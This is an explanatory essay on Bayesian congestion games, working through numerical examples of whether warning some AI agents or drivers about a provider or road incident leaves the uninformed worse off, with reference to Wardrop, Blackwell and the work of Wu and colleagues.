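# Does Privileged Information for Some AI Deployments Leave the Rest Worse Off?

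## Shared resources, incidents and what "worse off" means

When many users share a road, a server or a supplier, the time or money each spends depends on how the others spread out. News of a fault changes that spread. Drivers who hear of an accident take another road, which changes travel times on both roads, even for drivers who heard nothing. Transport researchers have modelled the effect of such news since at least the early 1990s. Their models are also relevant to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and call on outside services, because agents also compete for limited capacity and some of them learn of trouble before others. Whether that head start leaves the rest worse off depends partly on what "worse off" means.

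Suppose 1,000 agents, each working for a different customer, all need the same service and can get it from provider A or provider B. A is normally faster, but one time in five something goes wrong there and it slows down badly under load. Two hundred agents receive a warning before they choose, while the other 800 know only how often A has this problem. An *incident* is an event like this, which makes one route or resource worse to use and which some users learn about before choosing. The *informed share*, λ, is the fraction of all users who learn about the incident before choosing, which is 0.2 here.

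The numbers are made up, but the situation is ordinary. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) deals with agents that must choose among interchangeable providers while the load on each one changes. OpenAI's status notice of 11 August, *Increased error rates* (2026), reported degraded performance while the company was still investigating, so a customer whose software checked that page could learn what other customers had to find out from failed requests. OpenRouter (2026), which gives customers one point of access to many model providers, says its service includes resilience against the failure of any single provider.

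### Equilibrium on two routes

Suppose first that A has failed and all 1,000 agents know it. Let x be the share of them that use A. A request then takes 10 + 50x seconds at A and 30 + 10(1 − x) seconds at B. If everyone stayed with A they would wait 60 seconds, and any one of them could have an answer from B in 30. So agents leave A, A speeds up, B slows down, and the movement stops when the two take equally long:

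10 + 50x = 30 + 10(1 − x), which gives x = 0.5 and a wait of 35 seconds at both.

This is a *Wardrop equilibrium*, a division of many small users among routes in which nobody can do better by switching. In *Some Theoretical Aspects*, a 1952 paper on road traffic, Wardrop set out two criteria for how traffic might divide. Under the first, all the routes in use take the same time and any unused route would take longer. He thought this quite likely in practice, since traffic should settle where "no driver can reduce his journey time by choosing a new route". Under the second, which he called the most efficient, the average journey time is as low as possible.

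The two criteria usually give different results. In the example, the average wait is 60x² − 40x + 40 seconds, which is lowest, at 33.3 seconds, when a third of the agents use A. But A would then take 26.7 seconds and B 36.7, so agents at B would switch back to A until everyone waited 35 seconds again, about 5 per cent longer than the minimum average. Wardrop also found a small difference in a hypothetical case with three roads, but the difference need not be small.

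The waste arises because each agent considers only its own wait. With 500 agents at each provider, one more request at A adds 0.05 seconds to the wait of everyone already there, or 25 seconds in all. One more at B adds only 5 seconds in all. The agent making the request waits 35 seconds either way, so it has no reason to prefer B. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, explains congestion as an *externality*, a burden that one person's decision places on others who had no say in it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to shared AI computing platforms, where every job a provider admits raises the load for the rest, and points to prices that shift some of that load. OpenAI, for example, charges half price to customers who can wait up to 24 hours.

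Prices can in principle remove the waste, because if each agent paid for the delay it caused others, the efficient division would become the equilibrium. However, *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) notes that setting such charges requires knowing exactly how much demand there is. Without the charges, users end up at an equilibrium that is already wasteful. Better information merely moves them to a different equilibrium, and the definition of equilibrium does not require the new one to involve less delay.

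### Four comparisons

In the earlier case, only 200 agents receive the warning. On normal days A takes 10 + 10x seconds. The wait is 20 seconds even with all 1,000 agents on it, so everyone uses it. On bad days the informed 200 go to B and wait 32 seconds, while the other 800 stay at A and wait 50.

The uninformed agents are right to use A, where they wait 26 seconds on average across good and bad days, because an agent that always used B would wait 30.4. Each group uses the route with the lowest expected wait given what it knows, which is the condition for a Bayesian Wardrop equilibrium. The informed agents wait 22.4 seconds on average. The average would be 28 seconds if nobody received a warning, because all 1,000 agents would use A every day, and 23 if everybody did, because they would split evenly between A and B on bad days.

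| Comparison, with 200 of 1,000 agents informed | Now (seconds) | Benchmark (seconds) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The uninformed against the informed | 26.0 | 22.4 | Worse off |
| The uninformed against a world where nobody is informed | 26.0 | 28.0 | Better off |
| The uninformed against a world where everybody is informed | 26.0 | 23.0 | Worse off |
| Total cost, per agent, against a world where nobody is informed | 25.3 | 28.0 | Lower |

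So a customer who complains of unequal access and a provider who replies that early warnings help everyone could both be right about the same incident. The gap of 3.6 seconds between the two groups, called the *relative value of information*, measures the advantage of the 200 over the 800. The 800 still wait two seconds less than they would if no warning existed. *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2018) describes how informed travellers who take a detour relieve the affected route and so benefit the uninformed travellers who stay on it, although the effect weakens as the detour fills up.

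The warning harmed the uninformed if they wait longer than they would have without any warning. They lose by being left out if they wait longer than they would if everyone were told, and in this example they wait three seconds longer. The informed wait 22.4 seconds and would wait 23 if everyone were told, so they have a small reason to keep the warning to themselves, even though sharing it would reduce the total wait.

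Each of these effects could be positive or negative, depending on the circumstances. If some of the uninformed deployments had been using B all along, the 200 arrivals would have slowed them down on bad days.

### A lone chooser and a crowd

Accurate information can't hurt a single rational agent choosing alone. For example, an agent might choose between A and B, where nobody's behaviour affects the waits. The wait at A is 20 seconds on normal days and 60 on bad days, and the wait at B is always 30. With no warning, the agent picks A and waits 28 seconds on average. A perfect warning reduces the average to 22 seconds, and a warning that is right three times in four, whatever the state of A, reduces it to 25.5. Noise reduces the gain but can't turn it into a loss, because the agent can always ignore the warning and average 28 seconds.

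*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) states the idea in general form. It defines one source of information as more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, a chooser can use the first to achieve any pattern of expected losses achievable with the second. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever one could imitate the second source by adding noise to the first. He proved the converse only for two possible states of the world. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives the modern statement that, in any decision problem, a rational chooser never does better with the noisier version.

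This changes when other people can respond. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the point with two firms that make the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus the firms' combined output, and production is free. If the firms choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, the first makes 6 units, the second can do no better than making 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The second firm earns 7 less because it has accurate information about the first. It would do better if it could commit in advance to ignoring that information, but once the first firm has made 6 units, making 4 would earn the second only 8.

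Interaction doesn't always have this effect. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) notes that more information can't hurt the player who receives it. With congestion, the effect depends on how many agents get the information. If only one agent in a thousand gets a warning, it can't lose, because its own switch doesn't noticeably change anyone's wait and it is practically in Blackwell's position. When 200 agents get the same warning, their switching changes the waits.

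Economists know two other ways accurate news can do harm, both easy to confuse with congestion. One is the loss of insurance, which Hirshleifer (1971) identified in *The Private and Social Value of Information*. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 bushels in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, a neighbour has the opposite luck, and wet and dry years are equally likely. If they agree in advance to swap half their harvests, each gets 50 bushels whatever the weather. If a forecaster announces the weather before they trade, the lucky farmer has no reason to swap and the other is left with nothing. The total harvest is the same, yet both farmers, if they dislike risk, would have paid the forecaster to keep quiet. Hirshleifer noted that the harm disappears if people have already traded when the news comes out, and that where news lets them redirect production, that gain offsets some of the loss.

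The other is overreaction to public announcements. In the model in *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002), each person wants to match an unknown state of the economy, with weight 1 − r, and what everyone else does, with weight r. Each sees one public signal and one private signal. Because the public signal is the better guide to other people's choices, people rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, and any error in it moves them all in the same direction. Let α be the precision (one divided by the variance of the noise) of the public signal and β that of the private one. A slightly more precise public signal lowers average welfare exactly when α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

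This condition is narrow. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that the right-hand side never exceeds one eighth, so the harm appears only if the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as the private one. Morris, Shin and Tong, in their reply of the same title, accepted this but gave an example in which the public and private signals share a common error and the less precise of two announcements can be the better one. More fundamentally, Morris and Shin's warning about public announcements doesn't carry over directly to congested routes, because people in their model want to act alike, whereas users of a crowded provider want to avoid one another. Morris and Shin worked out that opposite case too, and found that people then give too much weight to their private signals.

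### What the routing model assumes

The calculation with 200 informed agents rests on six premises, and so do the theorems that generalise it.

1. Users are small and act separately. No single user's switch noticeably changes anyone's cost, and no operator steers many users at once.
2. Users differ only in information. Everyone on a given route bears the same cost and minds it equally. In the model of Wu and colleagues, expected costs differ between groups only because their beliefs do.
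3. Demand is fixed. The agents send the same number of requests however long the wait. Nobody gives up or puts the job off, and no new users turn up because the service has become faster.
4. The incident does not react to anyone. Chance decides whether A fails, with the same probability whatever users know or do. An attacker who picks a new target after seeing a defence would break this premise.
5. Beliefs are shared and correct. Everyone agrees on how often A fails and on how warnings go with failures, including the warnings that other users receive. Game theorists call this a *common prior*. In the example, the 800 know that 200 others will leave A on bad days.
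6. Play reaches equilibrium. A proof that an equilibrium exists, such as the one in *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026) for people who share a language model, does not establish that users will find it. *Realizing Wardrop Equilibria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) describes a simulation of two identical roads on which travel times never settled. They swung back and forth, because drivers were choosing on news only as recent as the last car to finish the trip.

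## Equilibrium when only some users know of an incident

With 200 of 1,000 agents warned, the equilibrium was easy to find because the other 800 preferred provider A whatever the informed agents did. Often, though, the uninformed also split between routes. Their split depends on what they expect the informed to do, and the best choice for the informed depends on how the uninformed split. The model of Wu and colleagues handles this circularity for any number of groups, any road network and signals of any quality. It can be used to compare how the groups fare, which is a different question from whether one group harms another.

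### States, signals and groups

A *state*, such as "clear" or "accident on road 1", is first drawn at random from a finite list. The state determines how travel time on each road rises with traffic. Drivers are grouped by the information service they use, and everyone in a group receives the same *signal*. A signal may be perfect, unreliable or pure noise. Two services may make the same mistakes or different ones, and one may be better at spotting accidents while the other is better at confirming that a road is clear.

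The common prior is a single table of probabilities, with an entry for every combination of a state and a set of signals. A driver who receives a signal uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state is and which signals the other groups have probably received, since those signals determine where the traffic will be.

A *Bayesian Wardrop equilibrium* is a division of traffic that meets the following condition for every group and every signal t the group may receive:

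if some members take route r after signal t, then E[cost of r | t] ≤ E[cost of r′ | t] for every other route r′.

Here E[cost of r | t] is the average cost of route r given what a driver can infer from t. An uninformed driver can infer nothing from t, so this is the overall average across good and bad days. Because the equilibrium condition concerns averages, a driver's choice can satisfy it and still turn out worse than another route on a particular day, as it did for the 800 agents at A whenever A failed.

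Other papers use the same condition in slightly different settings. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) lets a planner send each driver a private message, so two drivers making the same trip can receive different ones. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (2025) extends the definition from roads to any game in which each player's choice has a negligible effect on the others.

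### Two roads, worked through

The smallest interesting case in the paper has two roads and two groups of drivers, with total traffic equal to 1. Road 1 takes 20 + f₁ minutes on a normal day and 20 + 3f₁ minutes when there is an incident, where f₁ is the traffic on it. Road 2 always takes 20 + 2f₂ minutes, where f₂ is the traffic on it. Incidents happen one day in five. A share λ of drivers know each day whether there is an incident, and the rest know only how often incidents happen.

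If nobody is informed, road 1 takes 20 + 1.4f₁ minutes on average, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Drivers split between the roads until the average times are equal, which means 1.4f₁ = 2(1 − f₁). So 58.8 per cent of drivers use road 1 every day, and everyone's trip averages 20.82 minutes.

If everyone is informed, the two roads take equally long on each kind of day. On a normal day, f₁ = 2(1 − f₁), so two thirds of the traffic uses road 1 and the trip takes 20.67 minutes. With an incident, 3f₁ = 2(1 − f₁), so 40 per cent uses road 1 and the trip takes 21.2 minutes. The average over all days is 20.77 minutes.

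In the fully informed case, then, an incident moves 26.7 per cent of all traffic from road 1 to road 2. Write α₂ for the slope of road 2, and α₁n and α₁a for the slopes of road 1 on normal and incident days. The amount that has to move is

α₂[1/(α₁n + α₂) − 1/(α₁a + α₂)] = 2(1/3 − 1/5) ≈ 0.267.

This number is the threshold in the model. If fewer than 26.7 per cent of drivers are informed, they can't even out the roads however they drive. Road 1 stays quicker on normal days and road 2 stays quicker on incident days, so every informed driver follows the signal. Let q be the amount of uninformed traffic on road 1, which has to be the same every day. Road 1 then carries q + λ on a normal day and q when there is an incident. The uninformed use both roads, so both must take equally long on average:

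Solving 0.8(q + λ) + 0.2(3q) = 0.8 × 2(1 − q − λ) + 0.2 × 2(1 − q) for q gives q = (2 − 2.4λ)/3.4.

As λ grows, the number of uninformed users on road 1 falls faster than the total number of uninformed users, because they know the informed will crowd that road on four days out of five. Substituting q into the travel times gives an average of 20.82 − 0.19λ minutes for the uninformed and 20.64 + 0.52λ minutes for the informed.

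| Informed share | Uninformed (minutes) | Informed (minutes) | Relative value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 20.82 | 20.64 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 20.80 | 20.69 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 20.79 | 20.74 | 0.05 |
| 0.267 and above | 20.77 | 20.77 | 0 |

Above the threshold, only some of the informed drivers respond to the signal. Suppose 40 per cent of drivers are informed and all of them follow it. Even after the uninformed had adjusted, road 1 would take 20.71 minutes on a normal day and road 2 only 20.59, so some informed drivers would do better to stay on road 2. In equilibrium, 26.7 per cent of all drivers switch roads according to the signal, and everyone else, informed or not, might as well take the same road every day. On each kind of day, the two roads take equally long, so a single driver gains nothing from knowing which kind it is. Liu and Amin (2016), in *Effects of Information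 Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games*, had already found a threshold beyond which both groups do equally well.

The two providers in the earlier example behave the same way, with a threshold of λ = 0.5. Below that threshold, uninformed agents wait 28 − 10λ seconds on average and informed agents wait 22 + 2λ seconds, which is why the 200 warned agents had an advantage.

All of these calculations use the figure of one day in five, which is all the uninformed have to go on. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (Hu and Ferguson, 2026) gives an example in which a small difference in beliefs about frequency changes a driver's choice. The planner can only recommend road 1 to everybody. The delay on road 1 is 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, while the delay on road 2 is 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Drivers will follow the advice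 if they give the first state a probability of at least one third. If the planner's own estimate is exactly one third, a driver who thinks the first state is even slightly less likely will take road 2. The paper also proves that if the planner observes the state and recommends that state's Wardrop equilibrium, drivers should follow the advice whatever they believe about how often each state occurs, because no driver could do better by switching roads in any state. Mistaken beliefs about frequency are therefore mainly a problem for people who don't learn the state.

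### Why there is only one pattern of traffic

Wu and colleagues show that every equilibrium minimises a single quantity, the *weighted potential*. This rules out multiple equilibria with different costs, which would leave the effect of a warning on uninformed users undetermined.

To build it, imagine the drivers on one road arriving one after another. The first finds the road empty, the next finds it very slightly busier, and so on until the last driver faces the full load. Add up the costs they meet on arrival. Do the same for every road, then average over all combinations of state and signals using the common prior. In symbols,

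Φ = Σ π(s, t) Σ ∫ c(z) dz,

where π(s, t) is the prior probability of state s together with the signals t, the second sum runs over the roads, c is the cost of a road in state s, and the integral runs from zero to the load that road carries when the signals are t.

When a few drivers who have received a particular signal move from one route to another, the last arrivals leave the old route and join the end of the queue on the new one. The potential changes by the number of drivers, times the probability of their signal (the "weight" in the name), times the difference in expected travel time between the two routes. Any switch that benefits a driver therefore lowers the potential, so nobody can gain by switching when the potential is at its minimum. Conversely, if nobody can gain, no small move lowers the potential, and because the potential is bowl-shaped, it is already at its minimum.

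On a normal day with everyone informed, for instance, the potential of the two roads is 20 + f₁²/2 + (1 − f₁)². It is lowest at f₁ = 2/3, the equilibrium found above.

Each road carries the same load in every equilibrium because the model assumes that every road gets strictly slower as traffic increases. This assumption makes the potential strictly convex in the loads, so only one set of loads minimizes it. Since the loads determine travel times, each group's travel time is also the same in every equilibrium. The model doesn't determine which drivers make up each load. With 40 per cent of drivers informed, the 13.3 per cent who are informed but never switch could all be on road 2, or all on road 1 with more of the uninformed on road 2, without changing anyone's travel time.

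This argument depends on the common prior, because one potential can serve every group only if all groups assign the same joint probabilities to states and signals. Wu and colleagues point out that a potential may not exist when costs differ arbitrarily between players. The equilibrium can sometimes be unique even without one. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information*, add an operator who routes a fleet to minimise the fleet's total travel time, and treat the fleet and the independent drivers as two players with different objectives. They still prove that the equilibrium is unique, provided travel times rise with load and don't curve upwards too sharply.

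The potential and the total time are different quantities. On the normal day, the total time is 20 + f₁² + 2(1 − f₁)², which is lowest at the same point as the potential only because both roads take 20 minutes when empty. The two providers take 10 and 30 seconds when idle, so on a bad day their potential is lowest with half the agents at A and their total time is lowest with a third, which is the source of the waste described earlier. The two-road example is a favorable case because it has no such waste once everyone knows the state.

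### How the advantage depends on a group's size

The relative value of information fell steadily in the table. Wu and colleagues prove that it never rises as a group grows. More exactly, if drivers move from one group to another and all other groups are unchanged, the advantage of the group they join over the group they left shrinks or stays the same. This holds for any network and any signals.

The proof uses Ψ(λ), the lowest value of the potential Φ when the group sizes are λ. If a small number of drivers move from an uninformed to an informed group, Ψ changes by that number times the difference between the informed and the uninformed cost. The advantage of being informed is therefore the rate at which Ψ falls as drivers switch. Ψ is also convex, because a half-and-half mixture of the equilibria for two sets of group sizes is feasible for the sizes halfway between, and the convexity of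 Φ means that the mixture's potential is at most the average of the two. As more drivers become informed, Ψ therefore falls more slowly and may then rise, so the advantage declines to zero and may become negative.

This gives up to three ranges of group sizes. When the first group is small, its members are better off than those of the second. In the middle range, both groups are equally well off and the loads don't depend on the group sizes. When the second group is small, its members are better off. The paper calls a group with the advantage "minor". A group is minor if all its members switch routes in response to its signals, and it loses the advantage once it is large enough that some members needn't respond.

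If the second group is uninformed, the last range disappears, and an uninformed driver's expected travel time is never shorter than that of a driver in any other group. Showing this doesn't require the potential function. An informed driver can always ignore the signal, as a single decision-maker can in Blackwell's setting, and take the same route as an uninformed driver, with the same expected travel time.

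The argument depends on the paper's strict definition of "uninformed", under which a group's signal must be unrelated both to the state and to every other group's signal. A message that contained no information about the roads but revealed what other drivers had just heard would still be useful, because it would help predict where they were going. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como describe it as well established that better-informed users can do worse than uninformed ones. But in the model of Wu and colleagues, this can happen only if both groups have some information.

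### Accurate signals and independent ones

Their first numerical example is such a case. Ten units of traffic use two roads, with f₁ units on road 1 and f₂ on road 2. Road 1 takes 15 + f₁ minutes normally and 15 + 3f₁ minutes when there is an incident, which again happens one day in five. Road 2 takes 20 + 2f₂ minutes. One service is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, and their errors are independent.

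When very few drivers use the better service, they average 23.91 minutes and the rest average 25.27. When between about 17 and 96 per cent of drivers use it, both groups average 25.08 minutes. Above 96 per cent, its users take longer than the rest. When nearly everyone uses it, its users average 25.09 minutes and the few with the worse service average 24.77.

This happens because almost everyone already acts on the better signal. When they hear that road 1 is clear, traffic shifts until the two roads look equally good to anyone who has heard that message, so a driver who knows only the message gains nothing from it. But the message is sometimes wrong. On one day in 25, the better service misses an incident, and about 80 per cent of the traffic takes road 1 anyway. Road 1 then takes 39 minutes and road 2 takes 24. A driver with the other service has a 60 per cent chance of a warning on such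 a day. That driver also gets many false alarms, but following them adds little travel time because the roads are nearly balanced the rest of the time.

This result is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which ranks signals by what they reveal about the state. On a crowded road, a driver also needs to predict the traffic. Anyone with the 80 per cent signal could turn it into a 60 per cent one by reversing one message in three at random, and the degraded signal would be as good a guide to the state as the rival service. But it would be a worse guide to the traffic, because it would still tend to be wrong on the days when other drivers' signals were wrong.

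The effect is small here. The less accurate group leads by a third of a minute at most, and only when it has under 4 per cent of the drivers. The example shows little more than that it is possible for accuracy to backfire, but it does illustrate that a signal is more valuable when few others act on it.

The second example isolates that point by keeping the same roads but making both services right 75 per cent of the time. If they always send the same message, it makes no difference which service a driver uses, and everyone's trip takes 25.16 minutes on average. If their errors are independent, the average is 25.07 minutes for everyone, as long as neither group has less than about 12 per cent of the drivers. Independent errors save time because they make the drivers' response more graduated. With a single shared message, road 1 carries 7.9 units after an all-clear and 6.5 after a warning.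 With two independent services, it carries 8.3 units when both report all clear, 7.1 when they disagree and 5.9 when both warn.

For a small group, the difference is much larger. A handful of drivers with an independent source, no more accurate than anyone else's, would average 24.24 minutes, while the rest would average 25.16. By contrast, customers whose software reads the same status page have perfectly correlated signals, so a second subscription to the same feed would add nothing.

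### When users choose their source

Wu and colleagues then stop treating the group sizes as given and let drivers choose a service first and a route afterwards, with every service free and open to all. Adoption settles when no driver would gain by changing service, which requires all the services in use to leave their users with the same cost. Wu and colleagues prove that these *equilibrium adoption rates* are exactly the group sizes at which Ψ is lowest.

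In the two-road example, any informed share of 26.7 per cent or more is an equilibrium. Below that share, an uninformed driver saves time by signing up, and above it drivers are indifferent. In the example with accuracies of 80 and 60 per cent, both services can survive, with the more accurate one holding anywhere from 17 to 96 per cent of drivers. A less accurate service can therefore keep its customers indefinitely, so its survival is not evidence that it is as accurate as its rival.

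Another of the paper's examples has a single stable outcome rather than a range. In each of two equally likely states, one road has a travel time of 1 plus its traffic and the other has a travel time of 10 plus its traffic, and the roads swap roles between the states. Informed users always have shorter trips, so the only stable outcome is for everyone to subscribe.

Adoption stops earlier when drivers must pay for the information. Yang and Meng (2001), in *Modeling user adoption of advanced traveler information systems*, modelled the growth of paid traffic services among drivers who differ from one another. In their model, the time saved by equipped drivers declines as more people buy, until no further driver finds the purchase worthwhile. On the two roads above, suppose a subscription costs the equivalent of 0.1 minutes per trip. The time saved falls to 0.1 minutes when one driver in eight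 subscribes, and growth stops there. Subscribers travel for 20.70 minutes, and the fee brings their total to the equivalent of 20.80, the same as non-subscribers. Everyone is slightly worse off than if the news were free, when all would travel for 20.77 minutes.

This kind of choice removes the gap between groups, but only if the service is open to anyone who wants it. If a provider gave its warnings to 200 selected customers and refused the other 800, the 200 would keep their advantage.

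### Behind the informed, but not harmed by them

The theorem shows that, in the same traffic, an uninformed driver never has a shorter travel time than an informed one. This doesn't establish that informing some drivers harms the rest, because the theorem doesn't compare either driver's travel time with what it would be if nobody were informed.

In the two-road example, when a tenth of drivers are informed, the uninformed take 0.12 minutes longer on average than the informed, but 0.02 minutes less than if nobody were informed. On incident days, traffic on road 1 falls from 0.588 to 0.518, which saves each uninformed driver there 0.21 minutes because travel time on that road is then so sensitive to load. On normal days, its traffic rises from 0.588 to 0.618, which adds 0.03 minutes. The incident-day saving outweighs this increase because it is seven times as large, while normal days are only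 four times as common.

The gap can also close without helping the uninformed much. As the informed share rises from zero to the threshold, the relative value of information falls by 0.19 minutes. Only 0.05 minutes of that comes from the uninformed getting faster. The other 0.14 comes from the informed getting slower as more people have the same information. Someone who tracked only the gap might therefore think the uninformed gained almost four times as much as they did.

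On the mirror-image roads, uninformed drivers do worse than informed ones but no worse than if nobody were informed. With nobody informed, drivers split evenly and their travel time averages 6. When a share λ is informed, those drivers always pick the better road, and their travel time is 1.5 + λ/2. The uninformed still split evenly. Half the time the informed relieve the road an uninformed driver has chosen, and half the time they crowd it by the same amount. The average travel time of the uninformed therefore stays at 6 whatever the value of λ, which is between 4 and 4.5 more than that of the informed.

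Uninformed drivers lose by being left out, since everyone's travel time would be 2 if everyone were informed. On these roads, they have good reason to ask for the news but no reason to want it withheld from others. On other roads, they can be worse off in absolute terms because others know more. Whether they are depends on which routes they use and how travel times on those routes change with traffic, and can't be inferred from the size of the gap between informed and uninformed drivers.

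## When the uninformed gain and when they lose

Warning some users about an incident affects the uninformed only by changing the traffic they meet. When informed users switch roads, traffic gets lighter on the road they leave and heavier on the one they join. Whether the uninformed end up with shorter travel times than if nobody had been warned depends on when their traffic is lighter and on how steeply each road's travel time rises with traffic.

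### Relief when it matters most

Each request removed from provider A saves every other request there 0.01 seconds on a normal day and 0.05 seconds when A has failed. The warned agents leave A only when it has failed, so their leaving saves the agents who stay five times as much time as it would on a normal day.

The damaged road needn't carry less traffic overall for this to work. On the two roads with straight-line costs, suppose the uninformed rearrange themselves so that road 1 carries the same average load as it did before anyone knew about incidents. With p for the probability of an incident, a driver who takes road 1 every day still saves on average

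p(1 − p) × λ × (α₁a − α₁n),

which is 0.32λ minutes with the figures used there. Road 1 is then quicker than road 2, so uninformed drivers switch to it until the two take equally long again, which leaves each of them with the saving of 0.19λ minutes found earlier.

The uninformed can't lose in one common situation, where everyone makes the same trip and, without a warning, takes the same route, as the 1,000 agents did at provider A. That route already carries all the traffic, so the informed can only take traffic off it. An uninformed user who stays there is no worse off than before on any day, and one who moves does so because another route is better on average. The uninformed can lose only if traffic was already spread over several routes or if they are making a different trip from the informed.

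### When cost rises faster than load

The uninformed do lose in the following case. Total traffic is again 1, with x₁ on road 1 and x₂ on road 2. Road 1 costs x₁ on a normal day and x₁ + 1 on a day with an incident, which happens on half of days, on average. Road 2 always costs 2x₂², so doubling its traffic quadruples its cost.

If no driver knows about incidents, the average travel time on road 1 is x₁ + 0.5. Drivers split between the roads until the average travel times are equal, which happens when 1.5 − x₂ = 2x₂². This puts 65.1 per cent of them on road 2 and gives everyone an average travel time of 0.849.

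Now let a share λ learn each day whether there is an incident. As long as λ is small, all of them take road 1 on normal days and road 2 on incident days. Write u for the uninformed traffic on road 2, which is the same every day. The uninformed use both roads, so the two must cost the same on average:

1.5 − u − λ/2 = u² + (u + λ)².

With λ = 0.1, the solution is u = 0.6. Road 1 then takes 0.40 on normal days and 1.30 on incident days, and road 2 takes 0.72 and 0.98. An uninformed driver's travel time averages 0.85 on either road. An informed driver's travel time is 0.40 on normal days and 0.98 on incident days, which averages 0.69.

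| Informed share | Load on road 2 (normal day, incident day) | Informed pay | Uninformed pay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651, 0.651 | – | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| 0.1 | 0.600, 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.850 | 0.834 |
| 0.2 | 0.546, 0.746 | 0.783 | 0.854 | 0.840 |
| 0.281 and above | 0.500, 0.781 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.860 |

The last row shows the equilibrium with everyone informed. The load on road 2 then differs by 0.281 between the two kinds of day, so that share of drivers needs to respond to the news. Once that many are informed, everyone pays 0.860, more than when no one was informed.

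Road 2's mean load falls slightly, from 0.651 to 0.640, but the detours make its load vary from day to day. Because the road's cost rises faster as it gets busier, busy days raise the average cost more than quiet days lower it. At λ = 0.1, the load alternates between 0.6 and 0.7 and the average cost is 0.850, compared with 0.845 for a steady load of 0.65. For a cost of the form kx², the variation adds k times the variance of the load to the average cost.

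Nothing on road 1 offsets the higher average travel time on road 2. An incident on road 1 adds the same delay however many cars are there, so a driver who leaves on an incident day shortens the trip for those who stay by exactly as much as a driver who joins on a normal day lengthens it. Some uninformed drivers therefore move from road 2 to road 1, which raises the average travel time on road 1 until the two roads are equal again.

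The uninformed lose little. At λ = 0.1 their travel time is less than 0.2 per cent longer than it would be if nobody knew, while that of the informed is 19 per cent shorter. Even at the threshold, the uninformed lose only 1.3 per cent. Publishing the news would make an uninformed driver worse off, with a travel time of 0.860 instead of 0.850.

### Added delay or lost capacity

Whether the uninformed gain or lose depends on whether the incident makes travel time on the damaged road rise faster with traffic or only adds a fixed delay, and on whether travel time on the alternative road rises at an increasing rate as traffic grows. On the mirror-image roads, the incident added a fixed delay and travel time on both roads rose linearly with traffic, so gains and losses cancelled out and the uninformed always averaged 6.

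When both features are present, they pull in opposite directions. Let road 2 have a cost with a kx² term, let s₂ be its slope at the load it carries when nobody knows about incidents, and let ᾱ₁ be the average slope of road 1. For small informed shares, the uninformed gain if

s₂(α₁a − α₁n) > ᾱ₁kλ.

The left side comes from the relief on road 1 and the right side from the variance on road 2. The slopes s₂ and ᾱ₁ appear because the uninformed switch roads, which spreads each effect over both. Only the right side contains λ, because the relief grows in proportion to the number of informed drivers while the variance grows with its square. So if an incident increases the damaged road's slope at all, the first few informed drivers benefit everyone else, and any harm comes only as their number grows.

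If, for instance, road 2 stays as it was but an incident quadruples the slope of road 1, from x₁ to 4x₁, instead of adding 1, everyone's travel time is 0.860 when nobody knows whether there is an incident. The uninformed drivers' travel time falls to 0.825 when a tenth of drivers know and 0.794 when a fifth do, and everyone's is 0.786 once the share passes 23 per cent. Road 2's travel time is just as curved as before, yet the uninformed now gain far more than they lost in the first version.

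The uninformed can also gain without a quadrupling. If the incident adds 1 and makes road 1 a quarter steeper, so that its travel time is 1 + 1.25x₁, everyone's travel time is 0.879 whether all drivers know about incidents or none do. When only some drivers know, the uninformed do slightly better than that. The loss in the table therefore depends on an incident that leaves the road's steepness almost unchanged, and I don't expect many accidents to do that.

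The usual formula for road traffic has both features. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022) gives a link's travel time as its empty-road time multiplied by 1 + 0.15(f/c)⁴, where f is the flow and c the capacity. If the flow on a detour alternates between 80 and 120 per cent of capacity, the average delay is 24 per cent greater than with a steady flow at capacity. But an accident that closes half the lanes of the main road multiplies the delay there by 16 at any flow, and makes the curve 16 times as steep. Lane closures therefore favour the uninformed drivers who stay on the main road, whereas a long diversion around a closed bridge does not, because it adds the same few minutes for everyone.

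### Queues, rate limits and review teams

For several resources that AI agents share, service worsens at an increasing rate as demand rises. In the simplest standard model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and take random times to handle, the average time to get an answer is 1/(capacity − arrivals). Suppose the people who must approve agents' actions can handle 10 cases an hour. An answer takes 12 minutes on average when 5 cases arrive an hour, 30 minutes when 8 do and an hour when 9 do. If arrivals alternate between 7 and 9 an hour from one day to the next, someone who sends one case every day waits 40 minutes on average, compared with 30 if arrivals stayed at 8.

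As before, whether this hurts the uninformed depends on the incident. Suppose two such teams have 12 cases an hour to divide between them, and something goes wrong at the first team every other day on average.

- If the first team is short of staff on those days and can handle only 7 cases an hour, a case takes 20.4 minutes on average when nobody knows and 19.5 when everybody does.
- If the first team keeps its full capacity but must run an extra check that adds 12 minutes to every case, the average is 18.6 minutes when nobody knows and 19.1 when everybody does.

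In both versions, the uninformed already face the second figure once about an eighth of users are informed. The versions have the same queues and differ only in the kind of trouble, which is either a loss of staff or an extra check. Losing staff makes waits in the first queue rise faster with each added case, so each case that goes elsewhere greatly helps those who remain. The extra check doesn't have this effect, and the uninformed only suffer from the surges at the second team.

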